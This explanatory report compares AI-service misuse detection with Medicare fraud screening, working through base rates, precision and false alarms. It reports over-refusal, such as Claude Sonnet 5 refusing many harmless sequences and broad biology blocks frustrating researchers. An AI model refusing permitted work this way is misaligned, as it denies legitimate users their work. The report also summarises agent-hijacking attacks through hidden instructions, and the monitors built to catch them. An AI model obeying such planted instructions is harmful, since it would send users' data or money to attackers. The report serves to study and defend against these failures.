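# Base rates and false alarms in detecting misuse of AI services: lessons from Medicare fraud screening

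## Two systems that search for rare abuse

Misuse detection is the search for requests and accounts on an AI service that break the law or the service's rules. AI companies leave most of this search to automated detectors because no staff could read everything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the detectors for its Claude models must process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Most users do nothing wrong, so a detector has to find a few bad cases among many good ones, and it sometimes flags a good one by mistake.

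Medicare, the United States government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people, has a similar problem. Since 2011 it has run predictive models on the bills that doctors, hospitals and suppliers send it. Federal auditors have examined those models several times and published their findings, so outsiders have a long record of how a large screening system operates.

### Medicare and its overseers

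Medicare spends more than any other federal health programme. In 2024 it spent an estimated $1.1 trillion on care for about 68 million people, and it pays more than a billion claims a year to more than 1.4 million health care providers, according to GAO's *CMS’s Use of Data Analytics to Identify and Prevent Fraud* (2026). A provider is anyone who bills the programme, such as a surgeon, hospital, hospice or wheelchair supplier. Traditional Medicare, the part GAO reviewed, pays providers directly for each service they claim to have delivered.

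The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency of the Department of Health and Human Services, runs Medicare. It pays claims and looks for fraud, partly with a predictive model system called the Fraud Prevention System. It hires private firms, called program integrity contractors, to investigate suspects. CMS can withhold a provider's payments or expel the provider from the programme. Cases that look criminal go to the department's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which may investigate further, and the Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute.

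OIG also audits the department it belongs to, including CMS. According to HHS-OIG's *About OIG*, the office has full access to the department's records and must report both to the Secretary, who heads the department, and to Congress. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit and investigative arm of Congress, is outside the department. It has kept Medicare on its list of high-risk programmes since 1990, partly because of the programme's size and complexity.

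Common forms of Medicare fraud include billing for services that were never delivered or that the patient did not need, billing at a higher rate than the service warrants, and paying kickbacks for referrals. GAO describes a Texas doctor who signed thousands of false orders for braces and genetic tests, and hospices that existed only as suite numbers at a shared address. In the largest recent case, 15 suppliers allegedly billed Medicare more than $4 billion for urinary catheters that patients neither needed nor received. CMS says it stopped over 99% of those payments by suspending the suppliers.

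The word "allegedly" matters because fraud has a narrow legal meaning. It requires wilful misrepresentation, which only a court or another adjudicator can establish. An improper payment is a much broader category that covers any payment Medicare should not have made, or made in the wrong amount, for whatever reason. A clinic that enters the wrong billing code by mistake causes an improper payment but does not commit fraud. CMS therefore acts on potential fraud, and the number of providers it sanctions is not a count of frauds. GAO states that no reliable estimate of fraud in Medicare exists, and it is still studying whether anyone could produce one. The base rate, meaning the share of all claims or billers that are fraudulent, is therefore unknown.

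### What counts as misuse of an AI service

For an AI company, misuse is any use of its service that its usage policy forbids. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits text to its models, including people who use the Claude app and customers of other firms that have built Claude into their products. It forbids work on biological weapons, malware, fraud, election interference and sexual material involving children, as well as fake reviews, plagiarism and erotic chat. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which govern ChatGPT, forbid many of the same things, including academic dishonesty, and also forbid real-money gambling. Both companies restrict training other models on their models' outputs.

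A student who hands in a ChatGPT essay and a group that wants to grow a pathogen are both misusing the service under these rules, so it makes little sense to ask how common misuse is without saying which rule is at issue. The rules also change, and a new prohibition can turn customers into violators even if they do nothing differently. OpenAI lists 14 revisions of its policy since February 2021, the latest in force since 20 November 2026.

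Companies publicise their more serious cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps, surveillance systems for tracking dissidents and a hacking campaign that it links to Russian espionage. The company warns that these are its most notable cases, not typical ones. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported a similar mixture at OpenAI, which had banned accounts used for romance scams, for posing as law firms and for a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister.

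A company that detects a violation can respond in many ways, the mildest of which let the conversation continue. Anthropic can add instructions to the hidden text that guides the model, so that Claude answers a suspected spammer more warily, or it can stop the answer altogether. The fallback is a response between these two, in which a less capable model answers in place of the one the user chose. Anthropic uses it for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a detector flags a request about, say, virology or attack software, the system runs the request again on an older or weaker Claude model and shows the user a notice.

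Both companies also warn users, limit their access or close their accounts. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists narrower penalties as well, such as preventing a user from sharing a particular piece of content, and says that the company considers the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. After banning someone, OpenAI may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

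The companies refer a few cases to outside organizations. OpenAI reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house for such reports, and Anthropic reports it to the authorities. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) commits the company to notifying the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

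### Flags, false alarms and misses

Both systems rest on detectors that sort cases into suspicious and unsuspicious. A flag is a detector's signal that a case may be fraud or misuse, before anyone has confirmed it. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 cases, of which 100 are fraudulent, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 | 855 | 900 |
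| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The 45 legitimate cases that the detector flagged are false alarms, which technical papers call false positives. The 20 frauds that it let through are misses, or false negatives. Four rates follow from the table:

- Recall is the share of real fraud that the detector flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 80 out of 125, or 64%.
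- The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate cases that the detector flags: 45 out of 900, or 5%.
- The flag rate is the share of all cases that it flags, rightly or wrongly: 125 out of 1,000, or 12.5%.

People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, the false alarm rate is 5%, but 45 of the 125 flags, or 36%, are wrong. The gap grows as fraud becomes rarer. The table uses a base rate of 10%, which is high, to keep the arithmetic easy.

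Most detectors give each case a score and flag those above a threshold that the operator chooses. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people. If the operator in the example lowered the threshold, the detector might flag 90 of the frauds and 135 of the legitimate cases. Recall would rise from 80% to 90%, while precision would fall from 64% to 40%.

All of these rates depend on what the operator sets the detector to flag. Anthropic's biology detector for Fable 5 is a classifier, a model that scores text for signs of misuse. It targets a range of topics that deliberately includes "dual-use" research, which can serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. By that definition, a vaccine researcher's virology question that triggers the fallback is not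 a false positive, because the classifier worked as intended. This report counts that block as a false alarm because the researcher did nothing wrong and the concern here is the effect on legitimate users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

### What a rate counts

Detectors can count requests, sessions or conversations, accounts, claims, or health care providers. The same activity gives very different percentages depending on the unit, so a percentage means little unless the unit is stated.

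If 100 users each hold 10 sessions of 20 requests, there are 1,000 sessions and 20,000 requests. A detector that flags one request in each of 50 sessions flags 0.25% of requests and 5% of sessions. The share of users flagged could be anything from 5%, if five users produced all the flagged sessions, to 50%, if fifty users produced one each. All of these figures are correct, but a company that wanted to look restrained would report the share of requests because it is the smallest.

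When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, and it does not show what share of users met a fallback at least once. Four months later, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reported a 1% false positive rate per conversation for a different detector at Anthropic, in which the model assesses each conversation right after it responds. The two rates measure different things about different detectors, so they do not show that false alarms fell by four fifths.

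Zhang and colleagues also found that their method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful. This figure measures agreement with another detector rather than true recall, because it leaves out any misuse that the stronger classifier overlooks.

Medicare's models mostly score providers and generally do not judge whether a particular claim is fraudulent, so a rate per claim would describe something that CMS does not do. For fiscal years 2022 to 2024, GAO counts 1,160 payment suspensions and 709 referrals that law enforcement accepted. The suspension figure is a number of providers, but a referral may concern one provider or a whole network. One provider may also appear under several kinds of action, so GAO does not add the counts together.

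### Money, time and intent

Medicare and AI services differ in three ways that affect how each can treat a flag. First, the dollar value of a wrong Medicare payment is known because it is on the claim, so CMS can compare it with the cost of an investigation. That amount may leave out part of the harm. An Arizona couple, for example, took more than $600 million from Medicare and other insurers, partly by applying skin substitutes to infected wounds that needed different treatment.

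A missed misuse of an AI model has no such figure. The harm may be nil, because the model refuses anyway or the scam finds no victims, or it may be severe. In the espionage case that Anthropic describes, the attackers used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations and took more than 300,000 national identity records from one government authority. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 at launch because it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic, even though it expected the block to frustrate legitimate users.

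AI companies also often act within seconds. Automated checks run on every request to Fable 5 and can stop an answer before it begins or partway through. Medicare's computers automatically reject some claims that break payment rules, such as those for two services that should not be billed together, but CMS officials say they have no authority to deny a claim based on data analytics alone. When they suspect fraud, they can suspend payment while investigators interview patients, visit premises and read medical records, and CMS can still pay if the provider turns out to be honest. An AI company cannot take back an answer once the user has read it, but it can take longer to decide on a ban. At OpenAI, trained staff review a flagged account or conversation in context to decide whether it breaks the rules.

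A single request seldom reveals what the user intends. Anthropic's policy allows people to test the security of their own computer systems but forbids the same test on systems whose owner has not agreed, and the two requests can be worded identically. Biology has the same problem, because making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. OpenAI observes that a message may look harmless alone but worrying as part of a longer pattern. AI companies therefore look beyond the single request where they can. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then examines the summaries for each account. It also keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests.

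Intent is also hard to infer from a Medicare claim, which is one reason to study a provider's billing over time. But in a claim, the provider states that a named patient received a particular item, and an investigator can ask the patient whether it arrived.

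## Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Suppose one request in 10,000 is misuse, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. For every 10,000 requests, it will flag about 100 legitimate ones and at most one case of misuse, on average, so more than 99% of its flags will be wrong. The exact figure comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

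### The arithmetic of a rare event

Suppose that a service receives N requests. Call the base rate b, the detector's recall r and its false alarm rate f. Then bN of the requests are misuse, and the detector flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N requests are legitimate, and it flags f(1 − b)N of those by mistake. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

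If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are misuse, a detector with a recall of 90% catches 90 and misses 10. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate requests. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. If engineers cut the false alarm rate twentyfold, to 0.05%, false alarms fall to about 500 and precision rises to about 15%, but more than five in six flags are still wrong. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 11,000 legitimate requests.

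Better recall barely raises precision. A detector that caught all 100 cases but kept the 1% false alarm rate would have a precision of 0.99% instead of 0.89%.

The base rate matters as much as the detector does. This table keeps recall at 90%:

| Misuse per million requests | Base rate | Precision at a 1% false alarm rate | Precision at a 0.05% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 90.9% | 99.5% |
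| 10,000 | 1% | 47.6% | 94.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.3% | 64.3% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% | 1.8% |

With a 1% false alarm rate, nine in ten of the detector's flags are correct in the top row, but fewer than one in a thousand are correct in the bottom row. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a detector sorts correctly, does not reflect this difference. In the million-request example, the detector with the 1% false alarm rate is 99.0% accurate, while a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate.

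Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how police in Cardiff used facial-recognition software in 2017 to look for wanted people among about 170,000 football fans. The software flagged 2,470 faces, and 2,297 of those flags were false, so precision was 7%, even though the software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

### Axelsson's argument

In computer security, the argument goes back to Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). Intrusion detection systems search computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day. Each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. He then grouped the records, ten at a time, into 100,000 events, two of which were intrusions.

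Even if the detector catches both intrusions, most of its flags will be wrong unless false alarms are very rare. A rate of one false alarm per 100,000 events produces about one a day, and 66% of flags are correct. A rate of one per 1,000 produces 100 a day, and only about 2% of flags are correct. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms, rather than the ability to recognise intrusions, limits an intrusion detector's performance. He advised judging the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions expected, not the number of harmless events.

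The other half of Axelsson's argument is about how people respond to false alarms. His site has a single security officer, who also has other duties. That officer might have time to check every alarm, but Axelsson thought that someone who kept finding nothing would soon stop looking. In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he cited studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. He also repeated burglars' old advice to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms and less likely to react.

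Axelsson admitted that his probabilities were subjective and that nobody had run such experiments on security officers. His target of one false alarm in 100,000 also depends on his choice of unit. A site that judged whole user sessions instead of groups of ten records would have far fewer legitimate cases, so it could tolerate a higher false alarm rate. In the published tests he compared with his target, several detectors had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, while a few came close to the target.

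### A ceiling from the flag rate

People outside an AI company seldom know a detector's recall or false alarm rate. But the company may publish its flag rate, which is enough to put an upper limit on precision.

Correct flags make up a share rb of all activity, so precision equals rb divided by the flag rate. Recall cannot exceed 100%, and therefore:

precision ≤ base rate / flag rate

A detector cannot make more correct flags than there are cases of misuse. Suppose that a service flags 2% of sessions and that one session in 1,000 is misuse. Its precision is then at most 5%, even if it catches every case. For most of those flags to be correct, misuse would have to make up more than 1% of sessions. The reader still has to supply a base rate, which is hard to estimate, but can try several and see which conclusions still hold.

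Calculating the ceiling on precision requires the actual flag rate or a lower limit on it. Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions gives only an upper limit. If one session in 1,000 is misuse, precision is at most 2.5% at a flag rate of 4%, and at most 25% at a flag rate of 0.4%. The base rate must also be for the same category of sessions that the classifier is meant to flag. Anthropic's biology classifier covers dual-use research as well as misuse, so the share of sessions within its scope is larger than the share that is misuse.

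### What a good test score hides

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are common. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

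These detectors look for hijacking, not misuse by customers. In the attacks that Abbasi and his co-authors studied, an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent then sends data or money to the attacker, so the user is the victim. The results don't show how many of an AI company's misuse flags are correct, but the same arithmetic applies to those flags.

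One common measure of a detector is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate case. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC compares one attack with one legitimate case, it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector on which tools an agent called and on behavior such as how many steps it took. Its AUROC was 0.879. They set the threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new sessions, the detector caught 77.1% of attacks and flagged 19.2% of legitimate sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 203 alerts per 1,000 sessions, and about 15 of them would be correct, a precision of 0.076. Even if those 203 alerts included all 20 attacks, precision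 would be only 0.099. If 0.1% of sessions were attacks, precision would be 0.004, or one correct alert in 250.

A second detector, which read the order of the tool calls, ranked attacks better, with an AUROC of 0.936. This raised precision at the 2% attack rate, but only to 0.238, so about three in four flags were still wrong, and the detector caught only 68.2% of attacks. A third detector had an AUROC of 0.999, but it had learned to recognise how the test data were written. On a second collection of agent sessions, its AUROC was 0.520, hardly better than guessing.

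Precision also depends on how many of the legitimate cases resemble attacks. The test data included ordinary sessions and "hard negatives", which are legitimate sessions that look like attacks. The simple detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 comes from a mixture in which 27% of the legitimate sessions were hard negatives. Interpreting a published precision therefore requires knowing both how common the attacks were and how many of the legitimate cases looked like them.

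Many harmless requests resemble misuse, since work such as defending a computer network looks a lot like attacking one. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested how well a classifier tells the two apart. The researchers had a model rewrite harmful requests as 296 harmless ones on the same topics, for purposes such as education and fact-checking. A classifier trained without such examples flagged between 91% and 100% of them. After the researchers added examples to the training data, the classifier caught at least 98.4% of the harmful requests with a false alarm rate of 5%. But a model wrote the harmless requests to a template, so real ones may be harder to tell from harmful ones.

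*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reads a model's internal activity as the model writes. It catches 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. Because one figure counts passages and the other counts sessions, they can't be combined to give the share of flags that are correct. But if one session in 1,000 were misuse, and a detector flagged 5% of harmless sessions, only about 2% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every harmful session. The developers chose difficult harmless sessions for this test, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger the detector less often.

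Some researchers do allow for the rarity of misuse. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note that misuse is rare in the world but not in a benchmark. They avoid F1, a popular score that combines precision with recall and changes with the base rate, and instead report recall at a false alarm rate below 10%. This makes detectors easier to compare, but readers still have to calculate precision at a real service's base rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), which tested whether AI judges could spot covert manipulation in a model's answers, includes this kind of calculation. On one type of manipulation, GPT-4.1 had a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.82 when half the answers were manipulative. With the same error rates, precision would fall to about 0.19 if 5% of the answers were manipulative.

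### The trouble with an 8% base rate

Calculating real-world precision requires choosing a base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8%. The benchmark contains 1,000 step-by-step accounts of tasks, some of which end in an unethical act. A detector is given only the earlier steps and has to predict whether an unethical act follows.

At a base rate of 8%, Google's Gemma3-27B model had a precision of 0.349 and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Instruct had 0.445, so most of their flags would be wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a precision of 1.000 because it flagged none of the ethical cases, but it missed 31% of the unethical ones. On a test of this size, a detector that wrongly flags one case in 1,000 could easily get the same precision by luck. In the million-request example, that rate would still produce 1,000 false alarms and fewer than 100 correct flags.

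The 8% looks far too high for serious misuse. *PreAct-Bench* takes it from two collections of chatbot conversations and describes it as the share of user queries that are malicious, but neither collection measured that. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 7.1% of user messages as toxic, using a definition from research on offensive content. Only 1.75% of messages were attempts to trick the chatbot into breaking its rules. The messages came from two weeks of an anonymous public demo in spring 2023.

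The second collection is *WildChat* (2024), by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, who offered free access to ChatGPT without an account. One automated detector flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic and another flagged 6.05%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both. These are flag rates, not base rates, although the researchers checked messages that only one detector had flagged and found that most were toxic. Of the messages the second detector flagged, 88.51% were sexual. Erotic chat breaks the rules of some AI services, but it has little to do with hacking or biological weapons.

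The rate also varies greatly with the source. When Zhao and colleagues ran the second detector on five other collections, it flagged between 0.00% and 3.08% of user messages. *ShareChat* (2025) compared conversations from five chatbots and found that the average toxicity score was more than four times as high for Claude as for Perplexity. The spread makes it unlikely that one base rate fits every service, although a toxicity score does not measure the share of messages that are misuse.

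*PreAct-Bench* acknowledges a different weakness, that the behaviour of users is only a stand-in for the behaviour of AI agents. The choice of base rate has a large effect on the share of flags that are correct. In the benchmark's worked example, a detector correctly classifies 90% of malicious queries and 90% of harmless ones. If 8% of all queries are malicious, 44% of the queries it flags are malicious. If one query in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 0.1% of the flagged queries would be.

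### One person, many requests

False alarms also add up for anyone who uses a service often. If the false alarm rate is 0.05%, a single legitimate request has a 99.95% chance of passing. If errors are independent, the chance that 1,000 such requests all pass is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. After 10,000 requests, the chance of at least one is more than 99%.

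Medicare would have the same problem if it judged claims one at a time. It receives roughly 700 claims a year per health care provider. At that volume, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.05% of legitimate claims would have about a 30% chance of flagging an honest provider at least once a year. Models that score each provider as a whole avoid this buildup of errors, though they can still misjudge a provider.

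In practice, a detector's errors cluster by user, because one person's requests tend to resemble each other. A virologist asks about viruses every day, and a detector that wrongly flags one of those questions is likely to wrongly flag the next, while a poet may never trigger it.

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports false alarm rates that vary widely by subject. When its detector screened requests to the model Qwen3-8B, it wrongly flagged 12.13% of harmless cybersecurity questions, 4.50% of medical ones and 0.47% of legal ones. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it wrongly flagged 3.90% of the medical questions and none of the cybersecurity questions. When a company changes its model, it may therefore also change which users get the most false alarms.

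Clustering leaves the total number of false alarms unchanged but changes who receives them. Suppose 1,000 users each make 1,000 legitimate requests and the average false alarm rate is 0.05%, which gives 500 false alarms. If errors are independent, about 390 users receive at least one, and few receive more than two. If all the errors fall on ten biologists, each receives 50 and the other 990 users receive none. A company that reported only the average could not tell these cases apart.

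### What a weak flag is worth

A detector can be useful even when 99% of its flags are wrong. In the million-request example with a 1% false alarm rate, an investigator who read all 10,089 flagged requests would find 90 cases of misuse, but would expect to find only one in the same number of requests chosen at random.

Before the detector runs, the odds that a request is misuse are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. The odds become 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. With a false alarm rate of 0.05%, a flag multiplies the odds by 1,800, and they become about 1 to 5.6. This multiplier is a fairer measure of what a flag adds than precision, which also depends on the base rate.

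A flag that catches most misuse can still add little information if it also catches many harmless cases. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models refused to work on genetic or protein sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of toxin sequences and 6.6% of harmless ones, so a refusal multiplied the odds of a toxin by about 11.5. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of toxin sequences but also 37.6% of harmless ones, so its refusals multiplied the odds by only 2.2. If one sequence in 10,000 were a toxin, a refusal from Sonnet 5 would raise the probability only to about one in 4,500. A refusal is not quite a flag, since a model may decline a task without classifying the sequence as dangerous.

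A second check on flagged requests can raise precision. Suppose another detector with the same 90% recall and 1% false alarm rate examines the 10,089 flagged requests. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, it flags 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the legitimate requests, raising precision from 0.9% to 45%. But if the same virology questions trigger false alarms in both detectors, the second will confirm many of the first's errors and add little evidence. Repeated flags on one account have the same weakness, because ten flags on a virologist may all come from the same mistake.

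Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. Scientific American points out that most fire alarms are false, yet people put up with them because leaving a building is a minor inconvenience compared with the danger of staying in a fire. Losing an account over a false alarm is much more harmful than leaving a building. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that include a waiting time, because responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes detection pointless. Medicare can investigate a provider before it decides, so it can wait longer than most AI services can.

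## How Medicare turns billing patterns into investigations

The Fraud Prevention System (FPS) ranks health care providers by how suspicious their billing looks, and investigators then check whether anything is wrong. Congress ordered the system in a 2010 law and set aside $100 million for it. Until then, CMS had mostly paid claims first and tried to recover the money from fraudulent ones later, an approach officials call "pay and chase". According to GAO's *Medicare Fraud Prevention* (2012), CMS bought software that a large telecommunications company had used for about ten years to detect suspicious transactions, and hired contractors to write new models for Medicare.

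### From a claim to a risk score

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic with one therapist usually bills Medicare for about 300 sessions a month, then one month bills for 6,000. The claims first go through Medicare's automated checks for broken payment rules, which CMS calls edits. An edit can catch a claim with missing data, or a second appendectomy on the same patient. The edits may well pass all 6,000 claims, because each one names a real patient and a treatment that Medicare covers, and only the total is suspicious.

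In 2012, claims for medical services usually reached FPS three to five days after the provider submitted them. CMS generally has to pay a claim between 14 and 30 days after receiving it, so it has little time to act before paying.

FPS runs several kinds of model on the claims. One detects billing spikes and would flag the clinic's sudden jump. Another compares providers with peers in the same specialty or area. Rule-based models flag impossible billing, such as more than 24 hours of care in a day. If each of the clinic's 6,000 sessions lasted half an hour, they would take 3,000 hours, and a month has only about 720.

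Other models compare a provider's address with those of its patients, or map the links between providers to find possible collusion, such as a doctor who sends patients to a clinic that shares the proceeds with him or her. Predictive models trained on past fraud can pick out combinations of behaviour that are suspicious only when they occur together.

Of the 25 models in CMS's predictive analytics system by July 2012, 14 were rule-based, eight looked for abnormal patterns and only three were predictive. CMS has since added machine learning, but as of GAO's 2026 review, neither CMS nor the private insurers that GAO interviewed used generative AI to find fraud. Some interviewees worried that it would produce biased leads or fabricated information.

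In a demonstration GAO watched in 2012, FPS issued an alert each time a model found high-risk claims. It combined each provider's alerts into one record, updated it as more claims arrived during the day, and scored it on all the alerts. The clinic would therefore appear on the investigators' list once, with a high score, instead of thousands of times. FPS also draws on other data, including patients' complaints and a list of stolen Medicare numbers.

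### From a score to an investigation

CMS divides the country among five program integrity contractors, and the clinic's record goes to the one for its region. The contractor's staff first triage the lead, or decide whether it deserves an investigation. They look for patterns they know from earlier frauds, such as very many services for a few patients. They also need to rule out innocent explanations. Medical coders and health professionals help design the models for the same reason. They know, for example, that some billing rises every year with seasonal illness.

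If the clinic still looks suspicious, the contractor opens an investigation. Investigators may interview the therapist and the patients, visit the premises and compare the claims with medical records. The kind of anomaly the models found also helps investigators decide what evidence to collect. For this clinic, they would probably start by asking patients how often they had been there.

Human investigators can correct errors that a second model reading the same claims would repeat, because they can gather evidence that the claims do not contain. For example, a patient might say that she has never heard of the clinic, or describe her treatment there in detail.

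FPS is only one source of leads. The contractors also run their own models, some daily, and receive tips from patients, police and each other. They often combine these sources. When a tip arrives, staff check whether FPS has also flagged the provider.

### What CMS can do to a provider

A contractor that finds evidence of fraud refers the case to OIG. It can also recommend that CMS act without waiting for a prosecution. The table lists the main actions, roughly from least to most severe, with GAO's counts for fiscal years 2022 to 2024. The counts cover only cases from the program integrity contractors, and the first two include some providers more than once.

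| Action | What CMS does | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayment review | Holds payment until clinicians and coders have checked the medical records behind the claims | 1,163 |
| Automated denial | Sets its computers to refuse certain claims from that provider, such as all claims for one service | 26,819 |
| Payment suspension | Withholds the provider's payments while investigators examine the suspected fraud | 1,160 |
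| Deactivation | Pauses the provider's right to bill until it files a new application or confirms its details | 569, together with revocations |
| Revocation | Ends the provider's enrolment in Medicare and its right to bill | 569, together with deactivations |

Automated denials are so common partly because they include claims from providers under review who did not send their records in time. Such a provider may be disorganised, or may have committed fraud and have no records to send.

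CMS can suspend a provider's payments only if it has a credible allegation of fraud or reliable information that Medicare has overpaid. In fraud cases, it must consult OIG about whether the allegation is credible. During a suspension, CMS processes the provider's claims as usual but withholds payment, so an honest provider goes unpaid until the suspension ends. CMS imposed an average of 387 suspensions a year, or about one for every 3,600 providers that bill Medicare.

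Deactivation is usually a response to an administrative problem, such as an address where nobody is working or a change the provider did not report. After making unannounced visits to every hospice in Medicare, CMS deactivated 478 hospices and revoked 48, and another 318 updated their addresses, according to the agency's testimony to Congress, *Protecting Patients and Safeguarding Taxpayer Dollars* (Brandt, 2026).

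Brandt also reported 5,586 revocations in 2025, almost ten times the number of revocations and deactivations that GAO counted over three years. But GAO counted only actions that resulted from contractors' fraud investigations, while Brandt's total covers revocations for any "inappropriate behavior."

CMS is also widening its powers. LaPointe's *New CMS rule ties Medicare billing privileges to owner conduct* (2026) describes a rule that lets the agency revoke a provider's billing privileges because its parent company broke federal rules. Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026) covers a proposal that would make it easier to revoke the billing privileges of providers suspected of fraud or to refuse them enrolment.

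### Why a risk score cannot deny a claim

CMS officials told GAO that the agency may not deny a claim based on analytics alone, so even the highest risk score leads only to an investigation.

FPS does reject some claims automatically, using checks called edits. GAO's *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017) reports that CMS had installed 24 of them by May 2017, and that they denied nearly 324,000 claims in fiscal year 2016. One edit rejects claims from doctors who give the wrong place of treatment, because Medicare pays more for work done in a doctor's own office than for the same work in a surgical centre. CMS chose these edits to close gaps that fraudsters exploit, but each edit denies claims for breaking a payment rule, without estimating whether the doctor is dishonest.

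Private insurers work much the same way. In 2012, GAO interviewed nine insurers and five state programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. None used predictive analytics to deny claims automatically, and only two could deny or suspend a claim before payment even after investigating the lead. The five private insurers in GAO's 2026 review also used analytics to find leads, not to deny claims immediately. GAO picked these companies by judgment, so other insurers may behave differently.

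Private insurers do the same, which CMS's lack of authority does not explain. A likelier reason is that the claim itself seldom shows whether it is proper. GAO notes that identifying many improper or fraudulent claims requires reading the patient's records and exercising clinical judgment. A model can show that a clinic bills for far more physiotherapy than its neighbours, but not which of its patients needed treatment.

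The rule restrains CMS less than it appears to. A suspicious billing pattern can help investigators quickly place a provider on prepayment review or suspend its payments, and a suspension may cover everything the provider is owed. CMS therefore needs stronger evidence to deny one claim permanently than to withhold payment temporarily on all of a provider's claims.

### Fifteen years of use

When GAO first audited FPS in 2012, the system was running nationwide but was not connected to the computers that pay claims. It could alert investigators to a provider but could not hold a payment while they investigated. CMS had planned to add this function by July 2012, then postponed it to January 2013 without a detailed schedule.

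CMS also could not say whether FPS was working. Its performance measures included the number of software defects and requests for technical help, which do not measure fraud. GAO suggested counting how many high-risk leads ended in investigations, suspensions or revocations, and recommended that CMS set targets based on results.

The contractors also complained that some models produced many false alarms because they applied the same standard everywhere. If a city doctor's patients live far apart, he may be billing for people he has never met, but a rural doctor may have the only practice for miles. They said FPS also prioritized types of fraud that hardly existed in some regions, and following up those leads took staff away from investigations they had already begun. CMS at first told contractors to keep re-examining providers they had cleared. It later relaxed that instruction, changed how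 FPS scored some leads and dropped three models that produced too many false positives.

By the time of the 2017 audit, FPS had become a regular source of work, though not the largest. It supplied 22% of the contractors' new investigations in fiscal year 2016:

| Source of the investigation | New investigations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals, including complaints and tips | 1,395 | 47% |
| Contractors' own data analysis | 937 | 31% |
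| FPS | 654 | 22% |

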